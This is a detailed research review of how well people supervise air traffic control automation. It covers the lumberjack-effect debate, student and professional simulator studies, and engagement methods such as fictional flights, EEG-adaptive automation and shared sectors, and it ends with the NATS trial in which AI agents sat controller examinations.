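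Onnasch and colleagues' most influential finding suggests that the harm starts when software goes from only analysing information to also choosing the action. In six studies whose conditions spanned this change, the correlation between degree of automation and return-to-manual performance was −0.90. They concluded that people need to keep some part in choosing actions, and linked this to the generation effect.

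The −0.90 correlation seems to rest on only two of the six studies. The published table of individual results appears to include return-to-manual performance for only those two, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. Both were by Onnasch, Manzey and others in the same Berlin group, and both tested students. The idea agrees with the 2001 result and the earlier memory experiments, but the meta-analysis adds much less support for it than a correlation so close to −1 suggests.

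Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that the results should not guide the design of complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 studies had participants who were not students, and one of those four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. When they looked at the four studies separately, they did not find the pattern. Routine performance improved with automation in one, worsened in another and did not change in two.

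Of the four, only Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 study of conflict aids had measured performance after automation failed. It was also the only one of the 18 studies to test air traffic controllers. The meta-analysis recorded no effect in it on any measure, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that controllers detected one particular conflict better without the inaccurate aid. Merging several measures into one rank may have hidden that difference. A single study coded as zero is too little evidence to conclude that professionals are unaffected.

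### Licensed operators in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant carried out test procedures on the pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerized procedure system. During the work, a valve failed to close.

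More automation did not reduce the crews' workload or make them worse at handling the failure. Their situation awareness improved, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model had "little to offer designers" of complex systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They accepted that their meta-analysis lacked professionals in realistic settings, but argued that this experiment could not fill the gap. Their main objection was that the failure occurred in a valve, which was part of the plant, while the procedure system, whose degree of automation varied, kept working. An aid that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to a fault if the aid itself keeps working.

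This objection seems decisive for the question of supervising automation. The air traffic control equivalent would be a pilot climbing through an assigned altitude while the conflict software works perfectly. Controllers need to handle that too, but handling it does not test whether they would notice a conflict the software had missed.

The awareness result is also weaker than it appears, because the operators rated how important various plant measurements were and did not have to state their current values. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators could also have answered well from general knowledge of the plant.

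The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, but their performance did not change. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore gave the reports little weight, while Wickens and colleagues thought they deserved more. Ratings like these can miss a real problem, since Willems and Truitt's controllers noticed no loss of awareness when monitoring. Here, though, experts reported a problem that the performance measures did not show. They may have been judging what would happen if the procedure system failed, which the experiment did not test.

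Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures, and that it had only eight crews in each condition. A simple comparison of two conditions in the same eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for research of this kind.

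Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they saw no logical reason to dismiss null results as uninformative, and suspected that lumberjack effects outside the laboratory were trivially small. The null result from these eight crews makes it less likely that more procedure automation severely damages fault handling, but a study this small could easily have missed a moderate loss.

In 2024 the two researchers also challenged the idea that experiments should make automation fail by stopping or missing something. In several airline accidents, the automation worked as designed but acted on false information from a sensor. Conflict software that received a wrong altitude from an aircraft would fail in the same way. The controller would see the same wrong altitude on the radar display, so staying active would protect less against this failure than against software that misses a conflicting pair of aircraft.

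### Six unresolved conflicts

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested automation that failed during a simplified air traffic control task. Of the 204 University of Western Australia students who took part, half used lower-degree automation and half used higher-degree automation. The students accepted aircraft into a sector, handed them off, and prevented conflicts by clicking on the two aircraft, which made one climb 1,000 feet. The sector usually held about eight aircraft.

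With lower automation, the software coloured every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would conflict and others would only come close, so the participant had to judge each one and act if necessary. With higher automation, the software resolved a conflict as soon as the participant accepted the second aircraft, and logged the action.

Participants first practised for half an hour without automation, then worked three 30-minute scenarios containing 30 conflicts and 18 near misses. In both groups, the software missed the same six conflicts, two in each scenario, which participants had to find and resolve themselves.

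| Result | Which group was higher | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time to resolve the overlooked conflicts | Higher automation, by 12.1 seconds | p < .01 |
| Share of overlooked conflicts resolved | No reliable difference | p = .14 |
| False alarms to near misses | Lower automation | p < .001 |
| Trust in the automation | Higher automation | d = 0.95 |
| Workload | Possibly lower automation | p = .08 |
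| Task engagement | Possibly lower automation | p = .05 |

The pattern resembles the one from 2001, when monitors missed about as many conflicts as active controllers but reported them later. The experiment by Griffiths and colleagues also helps separate the effect of having authority from the effect of using it, which the 2001 experiment could not do. Both groups had the authority to intervene, but only the students with lower automation had to use it regularly. Those who rarely needed it were slower, so having authority does not seem to be enough to keep people quick.

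The delay was 12.1 seconds, much shorter than the 117.51 seconds that monitors lost in heavy traffic in 2001. Two aircraft flying head-on at 450 knots each would close 3 nautical miles in the shorter time and 29 in the longer. The tasks are too different for the ratio to mean much. The student groups differed by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). If the times followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen student with lower automation would be faster than one with higher automation about 63% of the time.

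Some of the gap may reflect how readily people clicked. The students with lower automation raised more false alarms, so they may have been acting on weaker suspicions, which would also make them respond sooner to real conflicts. The colouring could instead explain the false alarms, since it drew attention to near misses that the other group might never have examined. As in 2001, the response times cover only the conflicts that people caught.

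Neither group worked the test scenarios without automation, so the experiment shows how much worse performance was with one kind of automation than with the other, but not how either compares with fully manual control. The experiment also did not measure situation awareness, which would have helped show whether the slower group had lost track of the traffic.

### What predicted a good recovery

Griffiths and colleagues paused the task every three minutes and asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. They wanted to see if the ratings could predict how well a student would handle the next failure. If so, a future system might reduce its automation or reschedule some work before the person became vulnerable.

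The researchers compared each student with the other students and with that student's own average. Across both groups, students whose workload rating was one point above their own average were less likely to resolve the next overlooked conflict, by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.40. When trust rose by one point, students were more likely to resolve the conflict, by a factor of 1.36. Students who were generally more tired than others also resolved fewer conflicts. None of these ratings reliably predicted how quickly students responded when both groups were combined.

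The factors come from logistic regression and apply to the odds of success. For example, a student who normally resolves 80% of overlooked conflicts has odds of 4 to 1.

| Change from the student's own average | New odds | Chance of resolving the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 to 1 | 80% |
| Workload up one point | 2.29 to 1 | 70% |
| Fatigue up one point | 2.86 to 1 | 74% |
| Trust up one point | 5.44 to 1 | 84% |

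Even with higher automation, students did worse after their workload had risen. This is evidence against the idea that supervisors fail mainly because they have too little to do. Boredom may become the main problem below some level of workload, but the students had handoffs to manage throughout, so their workload may never have fallen that low.

The link between higher trust and better performance is more surprising, because trusting automation should lead people to check it less. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher trust may have reflected a better understanding of what the software would do. A simpler explanation could be that trust and skill both grew during the session, without one causing the other. The regression models did not include time, so they cannot rule this out.

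A 2022 study by the same group, with 102 participants in the same higher-automation condition, had found nearly the opposite. Students responded more slowly after their trust had risen, by almost 10 seconds per point among those who trusted the software most. Greater fatigue made some students faster, and workload made no difference. None of these results reappeared in 2025. Both studies used large samples from the same university and almost the same task, but their results conflict on which states of mind slow responses, so designers should not yet build a system that depends on knowing this.

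Differences within individuals made up 85% of the variation in response time. The same student might resolve one overlooked conflict quickly and another slowly. Some of this variation must come from the conflicts themselves, which were probably not equally hard to spot. Still, the result suggests that choosing people who are naturally good at monitoring would solve only a small part of the problem.

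### One failure instead of six

The software failed six times in 90 minutes, or once every 15 minutes on average. Participants also heard an alarm whenever aircraft lost separation, so anyone who missed a conflict soon learned that the software had missed it too. This gave them good reason to keep checking, so the experiment may be a poor guide to how people supervise software that has worked for months.

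In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) had the automation miss just one conflict. They varied participants' expectations by telling them how reliable the automation would be and whether its reliability would stay constant or change during the session. Before the failure, trust grew with time on the task. Participants detected the failure better if they had been told to expect lower reliability at that point in the session.

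That result is encouraging because a control centre could warn its staff when storms or unusual routes make the software less dependable. But the warning has to be accurate, and an unforeseen failure will tend to come when people expect high reliability. Automation also lowered workload and left participants feeling less engaged. Their performance on the tasks they still did by hand did not improve, so they do not seem to have used the spare capacity.

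In another experiment, with 192 participants, the Western Australian group compared single failures of different kinds. Some participants had only the colouring, some had only the software that resolved conflicts, and others had both. The table compares the other groups with those who had only the resolving software.

| Automation provided | What failed | Share of participants who missed the failure |
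|---|---|---|
| Colouring only | Colouring | 42 percentage points higher |
| Colouring and resolution | Resolution only | 8 points lower |
| Colouring and resolution | Both | 15 points higher |

When the colouring worked, it helped people notice 23.6 seconds sooner that the software had not resolved a conflict. People missed the failure most often when colouring was their only aid and the software left one conflicting pair of aircraft unmarked, even though they had been actively resolving every conflict themselves.

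This complicates the case for lower automation. In the experiment with six failures, students with the colouring were faster than the others and missed no more conflicts. With a single failure, they did much worse. Students probably learn to look beyond the coloured pairs after several failures, but have no reason to when they meet their first. Griffiths and colleagues could check this by analysing the first of their six failures separately.

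It also suggests that resolving conflicts does not keep a controller alert to the ones the software misses. Metzger and Parasuraman's active controllers both searched for conflicts and resolved them, so their advantage could have come from either. The students with colouring alone still resolved conflicts but did much less searching. If the advantage comes from searching, controllers who issue clearances but leave detection to software could still fail badly when the software misses a conflict.

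People may not pay closer attention to automation just because it is unreliable. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, participants monitored an autopilot that steered an uncrewed aircraft around obstacles. It chose the wrong side in 40% of trials in one condition and 7% in the other. The paper reports that mind wandering did not depend on reliability. But even the more reliable condition contained five errors, and participants had to acknowledge each of the autopilot's decisions, so neither condition resembles supervising a system that goes months without a failure.

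### Professional controllers and a faulty conflict solver

In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) analysed data from a simulation at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. Twenty professional controllers dealt with automation that malfunctioned, but technical problems corrupted the data of three. The controllers worked an en-route sector with more than 15 aircraft and up to three simultaneous conflicts, so their traffic was much closer to the heavy condition of 2001 than the students' traffic was.

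The simulation had three eight-minute phases, always in the same order. In the first, software adjusted aircraft speeds to resolve conflicts, listed upcoming ones and flagged unusual behaviour. In the second, the controllers worked without these tools, much as they do today. In the third, the tools returned with faults. The software marked some aircraft as dealt with when it had not resolved their conflict, and displayed incoherent warnings.

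The malfunction had no detectable effect on expert observers' ratings, the controllers' self-ratings or a combined performance score, none of which differed reliably between the three phases. When Borghini and colleagues picked out the controllers' worst moments, 16% fell in the phase with the faults and 42% in each of the other two.

These figures don't show that the controllers caught the faults. Borghini and colleagues wanted to relate brain activity to performance, and did not report how many conflicts the controllers detected or how early. Their combined score was:

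score = (expert's rating ÷ controller's own rating) × (1 ÷ response time)

The response time is how long the controller took to answer a pop-up question about whether they were satisfied with their handling of the traffic. If a controller answers in two seconds and both the controller and the expert give a rating of 4, the score is 0.5. If the expert instead gives 2 and the controller 1, the score doubles to 1, although both rated the work lower. Dividing by the controller's own rating was meant to correct for overconfidence, but it also raises the scores of controllers who rate themselves poorly.

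The order of the phases is another problem. The controllers had just spent eight minutes handling all the traffic manually when the faulty tools appeared, so they had little chance to fall out of the loop. They may also have become used to the sector by then. A fairer test of supervision would have introduced the faults right after a long period of working automation.

Professional controllers in the 2001 study reported conflicts late when they only had to watch traffic and manage handoffs, so experience did not protect them. Professionals might still be better than students at supervising automation, because they know how traffic normally behaves and may have learned to double-check their tools. Kessel and Wickens also found that people who had steered a system were better at watching it afterwards.

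The Western Australian experiments had enough participants to detect a moderate difference, but they were students doing a task simple enough to learn in about an hour. The nuclear and French studies tested professionals in realistic work, but they were small and did not measure how quickly participants noticed something the automation had missed. NASA's part-task simulations measured detection and resolution separately, but each had only eight retired controllers. Although the professional studies found no effect, they are too limited to justify dismissing the delay found in students. The 12-second delay in students is still not a good estimate of the delay to expect in professionals.

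### Which parts of the 2001 finding carry over

The delay in responding carries over best to supervising automation. It appeared among students who supervised software that resolved conflicts for them, even though they had full authority to intervene and the traffic was light. However, the software failed about every 15 minutes, and the comparison group had help with detection. It is unknown whether professionals would show the same delay with software that fails this way.

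The finding that monitors miss no more conflicts than active controllers is less certain. It held when students encountered six automation failures, but when there was only one, misses differed greatly between kinds of automation. Students who resolved conflicts themselves missed far more, which does not fit a simple rule that more automation means more misses. What people had stopped searching for mattered more than how much was automated.

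Monitoring and active control produced about equal workload in 2001, but this probably does not hold when people supervise software that works well. Bowden and colleagues found lower workload with automation, and the meta-analysis provides weak evidence of the same effect. A supervisor may therefore have more spare attention than the 2001 monitors had, but also more opportunity for that attention to wander from the traffic.

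In Metzger and Parasuraman's 2001 study, monitors were at a disadvantage only in heavy traffic, but none of the studies of automation failure compared heavy traffic with moderate traffic. The students' delay appeared with eight aircraft, fewer than the 11 in the 2001 study's moderate condition. Either supervising software impairs conflict detection at lower traffic loads than watching pilots does, or the students found eight aircraft as demanding as controllers find 17.

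The effects of long practice are also untested. Nobody has compared controllers who spent years supervising software with controllers who spent years directing traffic, because such software is not yet in service.

A good test of how controllers respond to the first rare failure would be feasible but would require many controllers. Each controller can be surprised only once, so researchers would need separate groups for supervising and controlling. They would need about 75 controllers in each group, compared with eighteen in total in the 2001 experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting a delay as large as the students' (d = 0.46).

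## Attempts to keep a supervising controller active, 2012 to 2026

If controllers report conflicts late because they are not actively controlling the traffic, giving them work should make them report sooner. Since 2012, researchers have tried adding tasks to a monitoring job, handing tasks back when attention falls, and leaving some flights for the controller to manage. Most measured whether people felt or looked more engaged, which can happen without their noticing problems any sooner. Few measured how early people noticed that something had gone wrong.

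### Extra tasks for monitors

In 2012 Pop and colleagues tested whether a more engaging monitoring job would stop vigilance from declining. Sixteen undergraduates at the Georgia Institute of Technology trained for six weeks on a simulator of future US air traffic control, then worked test scenarios over four weeks. They monitored flow corridors, which are lanes of airspace for streams of aircraft, and had to notice failures of the technology that kept the aircraft apart. The experiment compared two levels each of engagement and attentional focus.

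Vigilance declined significantly, except that students in the engaged condition no longer showed the decline after weeks of practice. *Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control* (Badea, de Rooij and colleagues, 2025) fairly cites this experiment as evidence that engagement improves the detection of failures, but does not mention the practice.

The need for practice makes sense if attention is limited. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes a theory in which sustaining attention gradually uses up a limited supply of it. An extra task would draw on the same supply, so it might help only once it had become easy. If so, a single-session experiment could end before the extra task began to help. Pop and colleagues also compared monitors only with other monitors, so their result doesn't show whether engaged monitors perform as well as active controllers.

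Wohleber also cites a 2007 study, outside air traffic control, in which the decline disappeared when people could act on the targets they detected. Acting on a target is closer to active control than doing an added task, because the action follows directly from the detection.

A simpler remedy is to ask supervisors about the traffic at regular intervals, using a method for measuring situation awareness, like SPAM, as an intervention. *Situation Awareness Prompts* (Kim, Borst and Mulder, 2022) tested this in a highly automated simulation. According to Badea and colleagues, the questions reduced the peak in workload when the automation failed but did not improve the manual control that followed.

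### Fictional flights among the real ones

Badea and colleagues took their idea from airport security. Baggage screeners rarely see a weapon, so some airports project images of fictional ones onto the X-ray scans. This gives screeners more to find and, if the images are varied enough, improves their detection. In the air traffic version, software controlled all the real flights while each participant steered a few fictional ones through the same sector, keeping them clear of the real flights and of each other. The fictional flights had their own colour and shape, so participants could always tell them from the real ones.

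Sixteen students and staff at Delft University of Technology took part. For 67 minutes they supervised about eleven real aircraft, and eight of the participants also had about two fictional ones to steer. The software made seven errors. It let four aircraft get too close to restricted airspace, sent two out of the sector at the wrong point and let one pair lose separation. Then it failed completely, and the participants directed the real flights by hand for 12 minutes.

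Participants with fictional flights reported more concentration and less boredom. They clicked at about the same rate before and after the complete failure, while the other participants became much more active after it (p = .021). But the group with fictional flights was not reliably quicker to report the software's errors, and was no better at directing the flights after the failure.

The experiment had little chance of finding an improvement, because all sixteen people reported all seven errors. The errors were fairly easy to spot because every aircraft flew at the same altitude inside a circle that showed the required spacing, and participants knew which three kinds of error to expect. An error occurred about every ten minutes, which participants said helped keep them alert. Someone who had gone weeks without seeing an error might benefit more from fictional flights.

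Five of the eight people with fictional flights made false reports, compared with one of the eight without, though chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. Badea and colleagues suggest that the people with fictional flights were watching more closely and noticed borderline cases, such as aircraft that turned late. But if so, they should also have reported the real errors sooner. These people may instead have been more willing to report anything odd.

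Some participants found the fictional flights distracting. The four who treated them like real aircraft reported the loss of separation later than the four who gave them low priority, but about as soon as the participants who had no fictional flights. Badea (2021) claimed better supervisory performance in *Gamification*, a master's thesis on the same experiment. The 2025 article reports no significant improvement, which is the safer conclusion with eight people in each group.

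Baggage screeners find fictional weapons through the same search that finds real ones, but fictional flights mainly give a supervisor conflicts to resolve. In the Western Australian experiments, many people who resolved every conflict themselves still missed a pair of aircraft that the software had failed to mark, so practice at resolving conflicts may not be enough. A method closer to baggage screening would insert fake automation errors that looked real until the supervisor reported them. Badea and colleagues preferred to mark the fictional flights openly, partly because hidden tests can cause stress and make people take real threats less seriously.

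### Automation that responds to brain signals

Constant extra work can distract a controller who is already busy, so a European project called MINIMA tried to add work only when attention fell. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) describes the project's test of this approach in the Munich simulation mentioned earlier. Fourteen Italian controllers supervised the traffic while electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity (EEG). Each worked one scenario with the automation fixed at its highest level and another in which the level could change.

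In the adaptive scenario, software classified the controller's vigilance every five minutes. If vigilance had been mostly low, the controller had to do more tasks by hand, took on a larger sector and answered questions about the traffic. The display also highlighted aircraft that the controller had neglected and pairs that might conflict within a minute. Full automation returned when vigilance recovered.

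| Average result | Fixed automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance score from EEG (0 is low, 1 is high) | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Time classified as low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in vigilance from first to last five minutes | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Eye fixations per second | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Workload rating | 38 | 43 |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant (p ≈ .002 for each), but the difference in workload could be due to chance. The vigilance score is also hard to interpret. The software learned each controller's signals from a 15-minute calibration run, treating the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. During those first five minutes, the controllers answered two questions about the traffic, and the lower level of automation also gave them questions to answer. A high score may therefore partly reflect answering questions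 rather than readiness to notice a conflict.

The eye movements are also hard to interpret. Controllers looked at new aircraft slightly sooner with adaptive automation (p = .045), but the average gain was a second at most, and a controller can look at two aircraft without realising that they will conflict. Di Flumeri and colleagues had planned to treat more fixations as a sign of greater vigilance, but the controllers made fewer with adaptive automation. They suggested that the controllers were instead taking longer and more careful looks. However, the system recorded time in whole seconds and the controllers made more than four fixations a second, so it could not measure how long most fixations lasted.

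The article's abstract mentions performance measures that support the system, but Di Flumeri and colleagues write in the discussion that they could not measure performance because full automation left the controllers nothing to do by hand. The researchers could have made the automation miss a conflict and given the controllers a button to report it. Without such a test, the experiment provides evidence that the controllers were more involved, but not that they detected conflicts earlier.

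The experiment also did not test whether the brain signals were necessary. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a third scenario in which the automation changed at random times. If random periods of manual work had helped as much, a schedule could replace the electrodes. The five-minute cycle is slow, since controllers monitoring heavy traffic in 2001 gave less than three minutes' warning of conflicts on average. The system also returns tasks to controllers when they seem least alert, which may be a bad time to take them over.

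Later work has not filled these gaps. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (2020) studied the brain signals of fourteen controllers, but their employer, average age and test site were the same as in the earlier study, so they are probably not an independent sample. A newer European project, CODA (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant), predicts the traffic and the controller's tasks and mental state. It then proposes tasks or flights to delegate to AI (Bonelli, 2026, *Human Machine Performance Envelope. Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant evaluation*).

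CODA therefore offers to reduce the controller's work, whereas MINIMA returned work to the controller. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) reports an earlier experiment similar to CODA, in which automation switched on when brain signals from twelve student controllers indicated overload, and their workload fell. Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues, who work on CODA, also want to keep controllers engaged. This can conflict with reducing their workload, because the delegated flights may be the ones that were keeping the controller involved.

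In its final validation, CODA reported improvements in workload, stress and fatigue, and controllers said it helped their awareness and attention. But a controller could be less stressed and like the system, yet still notice conflicts late. CODA has also reached only the second of nine technology readiness levels.

### Sharing one sector

Controllers could also stay busy with real work if software handled some flights completely and left them the rest. They would keep practising the whole job on their own flights, whereas most automation takes over one task, such as detecting conflicts, for every flight. De Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, studied this idea at Delft with professionals from the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Low Countries and part of Germany. The centre is developing such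 a system for simple, routine flights.

In a first experiment, the controllers chose which flights to delegate and mostly ignored the display's suggestions. Most rejected a division by area, with software handling everything in one sector and the controller everything in another. They preferred to divide flights according to how each one interacted with other traffic.

De Rooij then added single flights to pictures of real traffic and asked controllers how complex each one was. They reliably identified the simplest and the most complex flights, and their ratings depended mostly on whether a flight might come close to others. In a final simulation, controllers preferred allocation by interaction to a simpler scheme based on traffic flows, which was slightly less efficient.

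Counting pairs of aircraft helps explain why interactions are so important. Suppose a sector holds 17 aircraft and software handles eight of them.

| Who directs the two aircraft | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| The controller directs both | 36 |
| The controller directs one and software the other | 72 |
| Software directs both | 28 |

If the controller remains responsible for every pair that includes one of their own flights, delegating almost half the traffic removes only 28 of the 136 pairs. Delegating flights that are unlikely to come near any others works better, because most of the 72 pairs with only one delegated flight then need little attention.

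*Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) considers three ways to resolve a conflict between a flight directed by the controller and one directed by software. In the first, the controller resolves the conflict or delegates the other flight too, so that software directs both. In the second, the software proposes a solution and carries it out once the controller accepts it or, in a variant, unless the controller objects in time. In the third, the software steers its own flight around the controller's. This saves the controller work, but sometimes moving the controller's aircraft would be better.

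The first arrangement works only if the controller knows about the conflict. In a simulation, six controllers who could delegate flights seemed to pay less attention to the ones they had delegated. De Rooij and colleagues suspect that these flights drop out of the controller's mental picture, which would make mixed conflicts harder to find. Sharing a sector may therefore leave the controller a passive monitor of the delegated flights. One of the centre's existing software tools would help by warning of a predicted loss of separation up to six minutes ahead. But if an aircraft leaves its cleared route, the tool projects the aircraft's current track, so it may miss a conflict that a later turn will cause.

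Controllers had to detect conflicts in one of de Rooij's experiments, but that experiment used simplified, static traffic pictures to find out which situations demanded the most thought. The main results of the final simulation concern preference and efficiency, not how early controllers noticed mixed conflicts.

A shared sector would suit such a test well, because the same controller is active for some flights and passive for others. Experimenters could leave a few conflicts unresolved and compare warning times for pairs of flights the controller directs, delegated pairs and mixed pairs. If controllers were slower only with delegated flights, boredom or tiredness would be a poor explanation, since it should slow them for all traffic.

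### AI agents in a controller's examination

Controllers may eventually supervise software that does most of their present job. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British air navigation company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter tested two AI agents. The agents took practical examinations from NATS's five-month basic course for trainee controllers. In each round, an agent controlled simulated traffic in three 30-minute exercises while instructors watched and graded it.

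Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon searches for efficient routes that meet the safety requirements. After the first round, the developers changed Hawk's rules so it would identify conflicts earlier, and tested it again. The table shows whether the assessor found each skill satisfactory.

| Agent and date of test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
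|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The safety grades were low even though the aircraft stayed separated. Assessors noted that Falcon had no losses of separation in its exercises, and Hawk received a similar comment. But trainees must also ensure separation, which means giving clearances that keep aircraft apart even if nobody issues another instruction. The comment on Hawk listed six failures to do this and one unsafe clearance.

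This standard matters to anyone supervising an agent. If the agent ensured separation, the supervisor would be no quicker to notice a failure, but noticing late would be less dangerous. Suppose the agent clears an aircraft to climb through another's altitude and plans to turn it out of the way later. If the agent stops working before the turn, the supervisor has to notice within the few minutes that remain. If the agent had instead stopped the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the way was clear, the two would stay safely apart while the supervisor caught up.

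The agents' style could also affect how easily a supervisor notices mistakes. Carvell and colleagues found that Hawk's solutions looked more like the techniques taught to trainees, while Falcon tended to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. An unusual turn by Falcon might be either an error or an efficient solution, and a supervisor who waited to find out which would report errors late.

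The trial assessed the agents, not how well a human would supervise them. The instructors were in a sense passive monitors, since they watched the traffic and noted faults, but Carvell and colleagues report their grades and comments rather than how soon they spotted each fault. In a separate check, at least seven instructors graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The instructors' scores agreed moderately well (average correlation of .59) and were as consistent for agents as for trainees.

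The results published in 2026 from Borghini and colleagues' simulation in Toulouse also did not include detection times, and neither did the improvements that CODA announced that year.

The British recordings could provide a first measurement fairly cheaply. Once instructors had marked the time of each fault, researchers could replay the runs to other controllers and ask them to click as soon as they would step in. They could then run the agents live and have each controller direct some of the flights, to test whether this helped them notice the agents' mistakes sooner.
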